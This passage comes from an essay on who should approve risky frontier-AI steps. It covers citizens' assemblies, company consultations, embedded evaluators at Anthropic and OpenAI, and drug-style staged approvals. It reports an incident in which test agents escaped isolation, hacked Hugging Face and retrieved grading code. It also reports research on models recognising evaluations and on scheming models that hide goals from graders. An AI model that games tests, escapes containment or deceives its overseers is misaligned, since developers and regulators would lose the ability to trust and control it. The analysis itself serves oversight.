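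Speed is as much of a problem. A council that meets four times a year at even intervals has only about a 15% chance of meeting during any given 14-day wait, such as the one Anthropic has adopted. Axon's board held two official meetings a year. Meta's Oversight Board normally needs eight weeks' notice to meet in person and two days' notice to meet remotely. Schuett and colleagues note that a board that can meet only when the company asks can't respond properly to an emergency. To be useful to the dozen people, a panel would have to be able to call its own meetings within a day or two, and its members would need to know the subject already.

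Even then, the threat of protest works better for some decisions than for others. It can restrain a public release, because the company must announce the product to get customers. It has some effect on internal deployment, which may begin in secret but continues for months, so a protest in the third week could still get the model switched off. It has almost no effect on a pivotal act, which the team could finish before anyone outside heard of a resignation.

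For those faster or more secret steps, the panel's advice would need to control something the team can't do without, as it did in Sweden. A company that rents its computing power might agree with its supplier that the supplier won't provide capacity for a particular training run until the panel recommends the run. This would work only if the supplier knew about the run beforehand and was willing to lose the business, and the team didn't have enough chips of its own.

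## Citizens' assemblies

Even a panel that outside bodies have chosen well consists mostly of unusual people, such as professors and lawyers. They can't tell the team how much danger a bus driver in Leeds or a farmer in Punjab would accept in return for a cure for cancer. A citizens' assembly puts that sort of question to ordinary people chosen by lot. Its members spend several days on the subject before they vote, whereas people answering a poll have often had no reason to think about it.

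### How an assembly works

Ireland held one of the most widely cited assemblies from 2016 to 2018. Its first and hardest subject was the Eighth Amendment, which recognised the right to life of the unborn and so made almost all abortions illegal. The chair, the judge Mary Laffoy, explained the procedure to a committee of Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). A polling company recruited 99 members at random, within quotas that made the group resemble the adult population in age, sex, social class and region.

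Most people decline an invitation to join a citizens' assembly, and those who accept aren't typical. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for a Swiss assembly on AI. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses and got 734 answers to a questionnaire, but only 177 of those people were willing and able to give up four days. Graduates made up 44% of those who answered and 49% of the volunteers. For people well to the right politically, the figures were 11% and 7%. The organisers then drew 40 members in a lottery weighted to correct such gaps, which brought the share of graduates down to 38% and the share of people well to the right up to 8%. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as whether people like long meetings.

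The Irish members discussed abortion over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. They heard from 25 experts. Laffoy had chosen most of them for their impartiality, and they explained the legal and medical facts without commenting on the amendment's merits. Neutrality was harder on ethics, so speakers argued for each side. Six women described their own crisis pregnancies, and 17 campaigning and representative groups presented their arguments and took questions. Members could ask for more information, which the organisers supplied at later weekends. According to Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland* (2026), members discussed the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and anyone could watch the proceedings online.

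The members then voted in four rounds, with later ballots depending on earlier results. In the first round, 87% voted against keeping the constitutional article as it was. Later, 57% wanted the constitution to let parliament legislate on abortion, and 64% thought abortion should be lawful regardless of the reason. They also voted separately on a dozen specific reasons, and on how late in pregnancy each should apply.

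Laffoy delivered the report in June 2017. Its recommendations were only advisory, and a committee of politicians spent the autumn considering them before calling for a referendum in December, as the Council of Europe records. In May 2018, 66% of voters approved the change.

A random sample of 99 people can differ from the whole population by ten percentage points. On one Irish ballot, only 56% of members wanted to replace or amend the article, and a different 99 people might have voted the other way. A team shouldn't treat a narrow vote in favour of a dangerous step as the considered view of the public.

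The government told the Oireachtas (2019) that the whole assembly, which covered five subjects in twelve weekends, cost about €2.36 million. Members received expenses but no pay. The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly costs run over initial estimates* puts the cost of five weekends at €651,144, excluding staff salaries. Any frontier developer could afford that, but finding the time would be harder. Eleven months passed between Laffoy's appointment and her report, and almost eleven more before the referendum.

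### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have mostly used quicker methods and kept the decision for themselves. Meta has worked with Stanford University on several community forums that use deliberative polling. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them a balanced briefing, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without taking part, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of news during that period.

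The first forum, in 2022, was about bullying in virtual reality and involved more than 6,300 people from 32 countries. The second was about AI chatbots. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in 166 groups. They discussed whether chatbots should seem human, remember past conversations or take part in romantic relationships. Afterwards they viewed AI more favorably, especially those who had known little about it, and the views of users and non-users had moved closer together.

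It is unclear whether opinion changed because informed people worry less or because the questions were mild. The questions Stanford lists are about how a chatbot should behave, not whether Meta should build a more powerful one. In its announcement, Stanford mentions no promise by Meta to follow the results and no product that changed because of them.

Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a joint forum in November 2025 on AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses if the user had to approve each final action. Cohere, one of the six companies, said the results supported what it was already doing. The announcement mentions no binding commitment.

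The same method can test a law. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's. They turned the most widely supported rules into a constitution, the kind of list of principles that Anthropic uses in training, and trained an experimental model on it. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more stress on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and the model trained on it showed less social bias in tests.

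Anthropic was free to ignore all this, but it later added a principle about disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The public input seems to have had no further effect. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the constitution Anthropic published this January, with help from the model and a few outside experts. But she credits the 2023 experiment with showing that public input can make a model better and more legitimate.

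She is just as critical of OpenAI, whose programme on democratic inputs she advised in 2023. The programme paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of consulting the public, but she says it never grew to anything like the scale OpenAI could support. OpenAI also ran an exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project that began with a survey of 1,000 Americans. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, then the minister, said the main lesson was that people wanted OpenAI to be more accountable to its users.

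In August 2025, OpenAI published *Collective alignment*, for which it asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly matched, and where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the wording and left other parts alone. The participants therefore had some influence on the rules, but OpenAI decided which disagreements led to changes.

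Austin wants any system for governing AI to be representative, transparent and accountable. The companies' consultations were fairly representative of the countries they covered but hardly accountable, because participants had no way to object if a company ignored them.

Public institutions have asked citizens' assemblies broader questions, but these assemblies have no more power over the companies. A Swiss assembly of 40 members met in November 2025 and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. The members summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and wanted limits on the decisions that AI can make by itself. Such limits are somewhat relevant to a handover of authority, but the assembly was only advising politicians and society.

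In spring 2026, a one-day stakeholder assembly in Edinburgh brought together 99 people from government, health care, finance, universities and the wider public. The resulting report called for a full citizens' assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. The stakeholder assembly did not consider whether a company should let a model build its successor.

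### A global assembly to set the pace

Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Tang, want ordinary people to answer major questions about AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), they propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Amodei, Altman and Musk had all just spoken in favour of slowing down, but the race between American AI companies continued. Landemore and Tang attribute this to a second race, between the United States and China. Each government fears that if it slows down, the other will take the lead, and American companies use that fear as their main argument against binding rules. If the international race ended, the companies would lose their best excuse for racing each other.

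Landemore and Tang think this race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a situation Jean-Jacques Rousseau described, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and the others would then go hungry. They would all rather share the stag, so a hunter goes after the hare only if he expects somebody else to do so first.

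In this comparison, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each party, racing is worth 4, and waiting while somebody else races is worth nothing. With two parties, each should wait if it thinks the other is more than 40% likely to wait. With five, each should wait only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all four others will. If they decide independently, each has to be about 80% likely to wait, so a promise that would reassure two rivals may not be enough for five.

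Landemore and Tang argue that the parties need assurance more than force, because none of them prefers the hare, the smaller prize that each player in a stag hunt can catch alone. Each party must be able to see that the others are keeping their word, which takes verification and a witness everyone believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verifying, since they would see inside the companies' systems.

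But the companies hire those evaluators and set the risk thresholds the evaluators use. A rival could suspect that the thresholds were too generous or that the evaluators wanted to be hired again, and a rival government would have even more reason for doubt. An assembly independent of all the parties could be a more credible witness and judge the companies against limits they didn't set.

The argument depends on how much a lead is worth. If racing while everyone else waited were worth 15 instead of 4, companies would face a prisoner's dilemma, and assuring a company that the others would wait would make it more tempted to race. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but some developers expect an early lead to last, and an executive who also trusts the company's own safety work might well prefer to race unless there were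 a penalty for doing so.

An assembly also couldn't find a hidden data centre by itself. It would need inspectors who reported to it, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to let them in.

### Could ordinary people do it?

One objection is that people without technical training can't judge a frontier model. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) largely accepts this for technical questions. If a model has done something alarming, specialists have to quickly find out why, and telling an assembly all the details may be dangerous. Xiyue would ask an assembly how much risk society should bear and for what purpose, and later whether the people in charge had acted within those limits.

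The Irish assembly suggests that people who aren't doctors or constitutional lawyers can be quite exact about limits. Its members voted on a separate time limit for each reason for an abortion. An assembly on AI could vote in the same way on the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe for each of several possible benefits, and leave experts to estimate the actual chance. This might not go as well, because the Irish members could imagine each pregnancy they voted on, whereas few people have a feel for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million. The Swiss members produced sensible general proposals in four days, but none of the themes in their report involved a numerical limit on risk.

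A more serious worry is that whoever sets the agenda can determine the answer. An assembly that considers how a company should supervise its new model has already accepted that the company will use it. Laffoy chose the speakers for the Irish assembly and had to turn some groups away, and the order of the ballots decided which options members could vote on together. She limited her influence by publishing the papers, taking requests from members and spending much of an extra weekend on the wording of the ballot. For an assembly on AI, a body independent of the companies should appoint the chair, and members should be able to add the option of stopping altogether.

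Representing the whole world is harder. If a global assembly had 99 seats in proportion to population, India would have about 18, China 17 and the United States four, and more than 130 countries would have none. Many governments keep no reliable list from which to draw names, and some would punish members for what they said. A larger assembly could have regional quotas, and Meta's first forum shows that online discussion across 32 countries is possible. Public deliberation is also familiar in most of the world. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) mentions Indian Gram Sabhas, East African Barazas and Brazilian participatory budgeting. But a government that distrusts its rival may also distrust members from that country, because they could be punished when they return home.

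An assembly's recommendations take effect only if others act on them. The Irish recommendations became law because politicians took them up and the public voted. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of the Citizens' Convention on Climate without filtering them, but his government rejected some and weakened others. Landemore expects that a global constitution for AI would work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence because governments and campaigners keep citing it. She admits that many signatories violate the declaration every day. It has also had almost eighty years to build that influence, while a company could finish an irreversible step in weeks. For the assembly's limits to bind the dozen people, somebody with legal power would have to adopt them before the decision.

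Time is a problem for assemblies. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies (2024) announced a debate on five practical proposals for involving citizens around the world in governing AI. Two years later the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for global deliberation, was still holding workshops on a toolkit for local assemblies. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, argues that deliberation may usefully slow things down "just enough" for a decision to be legitimate and take safety into account. That is plausible for a law, but eleven months is about 24 times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait, and such a delay has drawbacks of its own.

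An assembly could avoid the delay by meeting in advance. Xiyue suggests that it set limits within which officials can act quickly in an emergency. But its advice could go out of date. A world assembly on the environment in the early 1970s might have worried mainly about dirty air, and politicians might then have quoted it for years as proof that the public didn't care about the climate. The limits should therefore expire, and a new group of members should review them.

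### Faster deliberation with AI

AI might shorten the process. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one way to do this, a system called the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a public question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system picks the draft with the broadest predicted support, the members criticise it, and the first model revises it.

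More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and independent judges rated the AI's statements clearer and fairer. Participants' opinions moved closer together, which didn't happen when people exchanged views without a mediator. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms, though support for the majority position also grew.

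Drafting a statement in minutes would save little time unless the organisers also recruited and briefed people much faster. Members of the Irish assembly spent about 80 hours in session on abortion, while the whole process took eleven months. Most of the remaining time went on recruiting people, finding speakers and preparing papers.

Landemore's August essay describes a three-stage process for writing a constitution for AI with public input. First, AI companies' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do for them and what it should never do. The result would be a draft constitution, an idea she credits to Bakker. Next, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, followed by a global one, would confirm or replace it. If time ran out before the later stages were finished, the first draft would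 still exist.

The first stage is technically realistic. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in a single week. But chatbot users aren't a random sample of humanity, and Landemore still expects the first draft to take months. She defends the draft's legitimacy by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected this. That defence works for a document that people can amend, but it is much weaker for permission to take an irreversible step, because the people left out could never correct the result.

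The AI could also influence the result. In one study, people discussed policy questions one-to-one with language models, and their opinions shifted modestly compared with a control group, in roughly the same directions as in earlier deliberative polls. Nobody had told the models to persuade. This may mean that a chatbot can inform people about as well as a forum can, or just that it is good at persuading them. Even a small shift can change the outcome. If 47% of an assembly supports a step and the AI wins over one opponent in ten, support rises to 52%.

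Landemore acknowledges this risk, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. It found that the models often had more extreme values than the average person and tended to reflect less moral diversity than exists across the world. She thinks a team of models in dialogue would leave a better record of its disagreements than a single model would. But a few companies control all of these models, and models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. Weinberg (2026) adds that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

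Her plan also relies on the companies' platforms, while the assembly she and Tang proposed a month later was to be independent of them. A company with a stake in the answer could bias it through the wording of a question or the order of the options, even if the model has no bad intent.

The risk depends on what the AI does. Stanford's platform uses AI to moderate its video discussions, which leaves the arguments to the participants. A model that explains the evidence or writes the conclusions has much more influence. Organisers could have some groups work with human facilitators only, as the Swiss assembly did, and see whether they reach the same answer as the other groups. They could also publish the participants' original comments so that outsiders can summarise them with a different model. If the team wants to know whether the public would trust its new model, neither that model nor a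 closely related one should help write the answer.

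## Outside evaluators and staged approvals

A citizens' assembly might tell the team that the public would accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical research. But it couldn't determine whether the team's model meets that limit, or stop the team if it doesn't. Outside evaluators can help determine whether the model meets the limit by examining it and the company's safeguards. Stopping the team requires a body with authority, such as an agency that must approve each step before the next one begins. Anthropic and OpenAI have now given outside evaluators access, but no American law requires them to get outside approval before using a new model internally.

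### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, but until recently outsiders often tested only the last one, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this misses some of the worst risks. A company may lose control of a model during internal deployment, long before release. Many dangers depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. Models also increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them.

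An incident in July 2026 showed that trouble can start as early as the testing stage. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a large group of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

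According to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, where they changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code. This should worry anyone who relies on a company's test results to make a decision.

Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is clearly right about the timing. An evaluator working inside OpenAI might have asked whether the agents were really isolated, or read some of their messages. But OpenAI's own staff had at least as much access and didn't prevent the attack, so an evaluator working there might not have prevented it either.

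*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that signs of models recognising tests rose from 1–2% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% with experimental models. Models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they strengthened it. A good test result can therefore partly reflect how well the model recognises tests.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) discusses the most dangerous case, which it calls scheming. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Researchers can catch it unless it both chooses the right moments to act on those goals and reasons in a way too obscure for them to follow.

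A model might fail at one of these halfway through training and succeed at both by the end. An early checkpoint might write openly about tricking its graders. If the developer then trains the model on better-sounding reasoning, the final checkpoint may still have the same goal but no longer mention it. So Apollo wants outsiders to examine the training run as well as the final model.

Outside evaluators could start by running the same tests on many checkpoints and looking for a bad tendency that appears and then vanishes. With more access, they could read the training data and see what behaviour the developer had rewarded. They could also review a log of every problem the developer saw and how it responded. Each repair may have been sensible, but after dozens, the developer may just have selected a model that looks good to the people repairing it.

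Apollo intends to do this work itself, so it would gain if the practice spread. But it acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a model develop this kind of stable, ambitious scheming in ordinary training, so nobody knows which tests would find it. Apollo also expects that assessments can run alongside training and need not delay a release.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Amodei and then Altman promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Their companies have kept that promise to very different degrees.

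Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic gave them company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can make them remove information in a few predefined categories, such as customers' data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

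METR has already used its access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which a test of a finished model could not show. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, for which METR took no payment. Over eleven weeks, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held some fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though figures near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

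The dozen people need this kind of estimate, and METR has shown that it will disagree with a company it evaluates. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to the August edition. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic gave METR more access after the critical May review, which is a good sign, but we can't tell from one case how a company would treat an evaluator who wanted it to stop a profitable project.

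Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. But for this assessment Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, which is much broader than the few categories it had described three weeks earlier.

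By contrast, redactions caused little trouble in METR's pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that it marks. Redaction seems to hurt most when evaluators are assessing how fast a company is advancing, because that evidence is also what rivals would most like to have.

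On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower arrangements with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models).

| Evaluator | Assignment | Terms worth noticing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, assessing risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto on publication, but Anthropic can redact |
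| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert control | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a planned test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, reviewing tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | No publication of results about internal-only models |
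| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unflattering. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He approves of all four evaluators chosen, though he thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, and he says the programme doesn't meet Altman's September promise. Transluce says the same about its own pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It describes access to at least one unreleased model and the model's raw reasoning, which outsiders rarely get, but says this is not comparable to an employee's access.

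Critics have focused on whom the evaluators may talk to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

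The restriction matters because an evaluator can learn from documents only what they think to ask about. An engineer might mention over lunch that the monitor was off for a week in March, but few will say so if their employer has to join the conversation first.

### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly that OpenAI had narrowed its work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026), researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may now be unable to reach any definite finding.

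The published plan helps explain how both sides could believe they were right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas, including whether models try to subvert control during internal deployment. Answering that question requires studying more than one part of one training run. But in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI promised first-stage access to "selected" models and checkpoints, which the company itself chooses.

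A better agreement would base the evaluator's access on the claim it has to check. If the claim is that no version of this model has tried to disable its monitors, the evaluator should be able to examine any version and any monitoring record, and the company should have to explain each refusal in writing. Transluce already has part of this. It can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo also kept the right to describe its limits, which is why the public heard about the dispute in December instead of reading a vague report in the spring.

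### Evidence without authority

Even if an evaluator tells the dozen people that their model has been sabotaging its own tests, they can still go ahead. The evaluator could threaten to publish, but that might not work because the model is for internal use. Under Transluce's terms, the public would learn nothing about a model that OpenAI used only internally.

Transluce will send its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes there. In 2024 OpenAI said that this committee could delay a model's release until the committee was satisfied about safety. Of everyone involved in these agreements, the committee comes closest to being able to refuse a release. But its members are directors of the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so its approval wouldn't come from outside.

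Giving an outside evaluator a veto isn't clearly the answer either. Staff are less candid with interviewers who can stop their project. An evaluator with a veto would also have to decide how much danger is acceptable, and that decision should be made by someone accountable to the public. Bank supervision is a reasonable model. On-site examiners gather facts, and their agency decides whether to restrict the bank.

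### How medicine does it

Under staged approval, a project may take its next step only after an outside body has agreed. Drug regulation is a familiar example. In the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results from animal and laboratory tests before trying a new drug on people. The FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial. A first trial usually has between 20 and 100 participants and is mainly meant to find a safe dose. The next involves up to several hundred patients, and the largest trials typically have between 300 and 3,000. Only after these trials can the company ask to sell the drug, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach that point.

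The numbers rise because each stage can rule out only fairly common dangers. If none of the *n* people who take a drug has a certain reaction, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 30 people that means below one in ten, and after 3,000, below one in a thousand. A side effect that kills one patient in 20,000 would probably still be undetected when the drug went on sale, so regulators keep collecting reports afterwards.

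A small first stage can still be dangerous if its steps come too quickly for anyone to learn from them. In London in 2006, six healthy men took an experimental drug called TGN1412, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. The doctors treated them about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first fell ill. All suffered organ failure, although they survived. An official inquiry recommended that in trials like this one, doctors should treat one person and wait before treating the next.

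### The same idea applied to a model

Developers have released models in stages before, but they approved each stage themselves. In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model. The delay gave outside researchers some time to study the risk, but no outsider could have extended it.

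A more serious case came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding security holes in software. Here too, the company itself chose who got early access. It gave the model to a limited group of organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair important programs before attackers had anything similar.

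A release is also near the end of the story. For the dozen people's model, an approval scheme could have five steps.

| Step | What could go wrong | What an approver could ask for first |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to deceive its graders, or someone steals it | A test of the company's security and a plan for outsiders to examine checkpoints |
| Internal use | Agents escape their limits | Tests of several checkpoints, and proof that the monitors cover every use |
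| Building a successor | A hidden flaw passes to the next model | Weeks of monitored internal use, and a trial in which monitors have to catch deliberate sabotage |
| Limited release | Selected customers misuse the model or lose control of their access | Attempts by outside experts to break the safeguards |
| General release | Many people misuse it at once | The record of the limited release |

In a drug trial, the danger grows as more people take the drug, so the last approval is the most important. With AI, the third step may be the most dangerous even though no customer has used the model yet, and a law that covers only releases would not apply to that step.

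The comparison with drugs is weakest on evidence, because a drug has the same effect on a patient whether or not the trial is over, while a scheming model that could tell limited release from general release might behave perfectly until the last approval. The 3/*n* rule would then understate the risk, however large *n* was. Evidence from training and from the model's internal workings is therefore more useful here than a long record of good behaviour. Small first steps still help against ordinary faults, such as monitors that don't cover some of the company's computers.

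Unlike pills, models also change after approval. The UK AI Security Institute describes testing a system at intervals throughout its life, and again when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when its developer adds something like web search, or when outside research makes new abilities possible. The same events could be grounds for reopening an approval, just as a team should return to its advisory panel when it has a new use in mind.

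### Who could say no

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, gives nobody outside those companies a veto. Anthropic describes its part as a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way of keeping the same pledge. A company could satisfy the pledge's wording by giving auditors or evaluators a lot of access or very little.

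Amodei's November principles, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would go much further. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check that safeguards work as described. The government could block any commercial release, training run or internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. The waiting period for using a new model to improve later ones would also apply.

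This proposal would cover the dozen people's decision, and strikingly, it came from the head of a frontier developer. But it is only an outline, and it leaves open how large a risk is unacceptable and who would hear an appeal.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, and as of 4 December 2026 none was law. The newsletter Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

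| Proposal | Who could say no | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | Voluntary use of outside auditors or evaluators |
| Amodei's principles | The government, for releases, training and internal use | Mandatory tests, embedded evaluators and a waiting period |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The new regulator, by blocking a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
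| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government, by withholding approval | Approval needed before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | The government, by blocking a model or limiting how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against others |

The bills differ most in whether a company can proceed if the government does nothing. It can under a bill that only gives the government the power to block, but it has to wait under one that requires approval.

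American drug law worked mostly in the first way until 1962. A company could start selling a new drug 60 days after it applied, unless the FDA objected. When a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, had to keep finding the application incomplete to stop it going through. Nobody had yet shown that the drug harmed unborn children. Thalidomide went on to cause severe defects in more than 10,000 babies, nearly all in countries that had allowed it. Congress then changed the law so that companies had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval.

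For a choice that can't be undone, the second rule is safer, since an overworked agency can miss a deadline. That rule matters even more for internal use, because a regulator can't block a plan it hasn't heard of. The MONITOR Act includes it but applies it to release, so the approval requirement alone wouldn't cover the dozen people. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators where they could learn of such a plan in advance, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and it has only one Republican backer.

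### The June 2026 intervention

The US government has already restricted frontier models without any of these laws. In June 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but only after both models had been released.

The June order showed that the government can act against a particular model, and that a company will cut off some of its customers when it does. An order like this is feasible only while customers reach the model through servers, since nobody could have recalled published weights. The order governed who could use the models, so it set no precedent for a staged approval, which would determine what a company may do with a model next and on what evidence.

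### Nobody agrees what counts as proof

A regulator that can refuse approval needs some idea of what would justify granting it. A drug company can compare patients who take its drug with patients who don't, but there is no equivalent trial for a model that might sabotage its successor.

Developers offer a safety case, a structured argument that they are managing the risks of an activity well enough. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's version consists of safety claims, each specific enough to test against evidence. "The model is safe" would be too vague, but a company could claim that "No checkpoint from this run tried to switch off its monitor in 50,000 tasks," as long as it also stated which tasks it used and what they couldn't show. TheAI developer must also state in the safety case whatever risk remains.

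Even well-informed people can disagree about such a case. METR saw Anthropic's private data, so it had at least as much evidence as an agency would have. It agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk, but not about whether the models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what it added up to.

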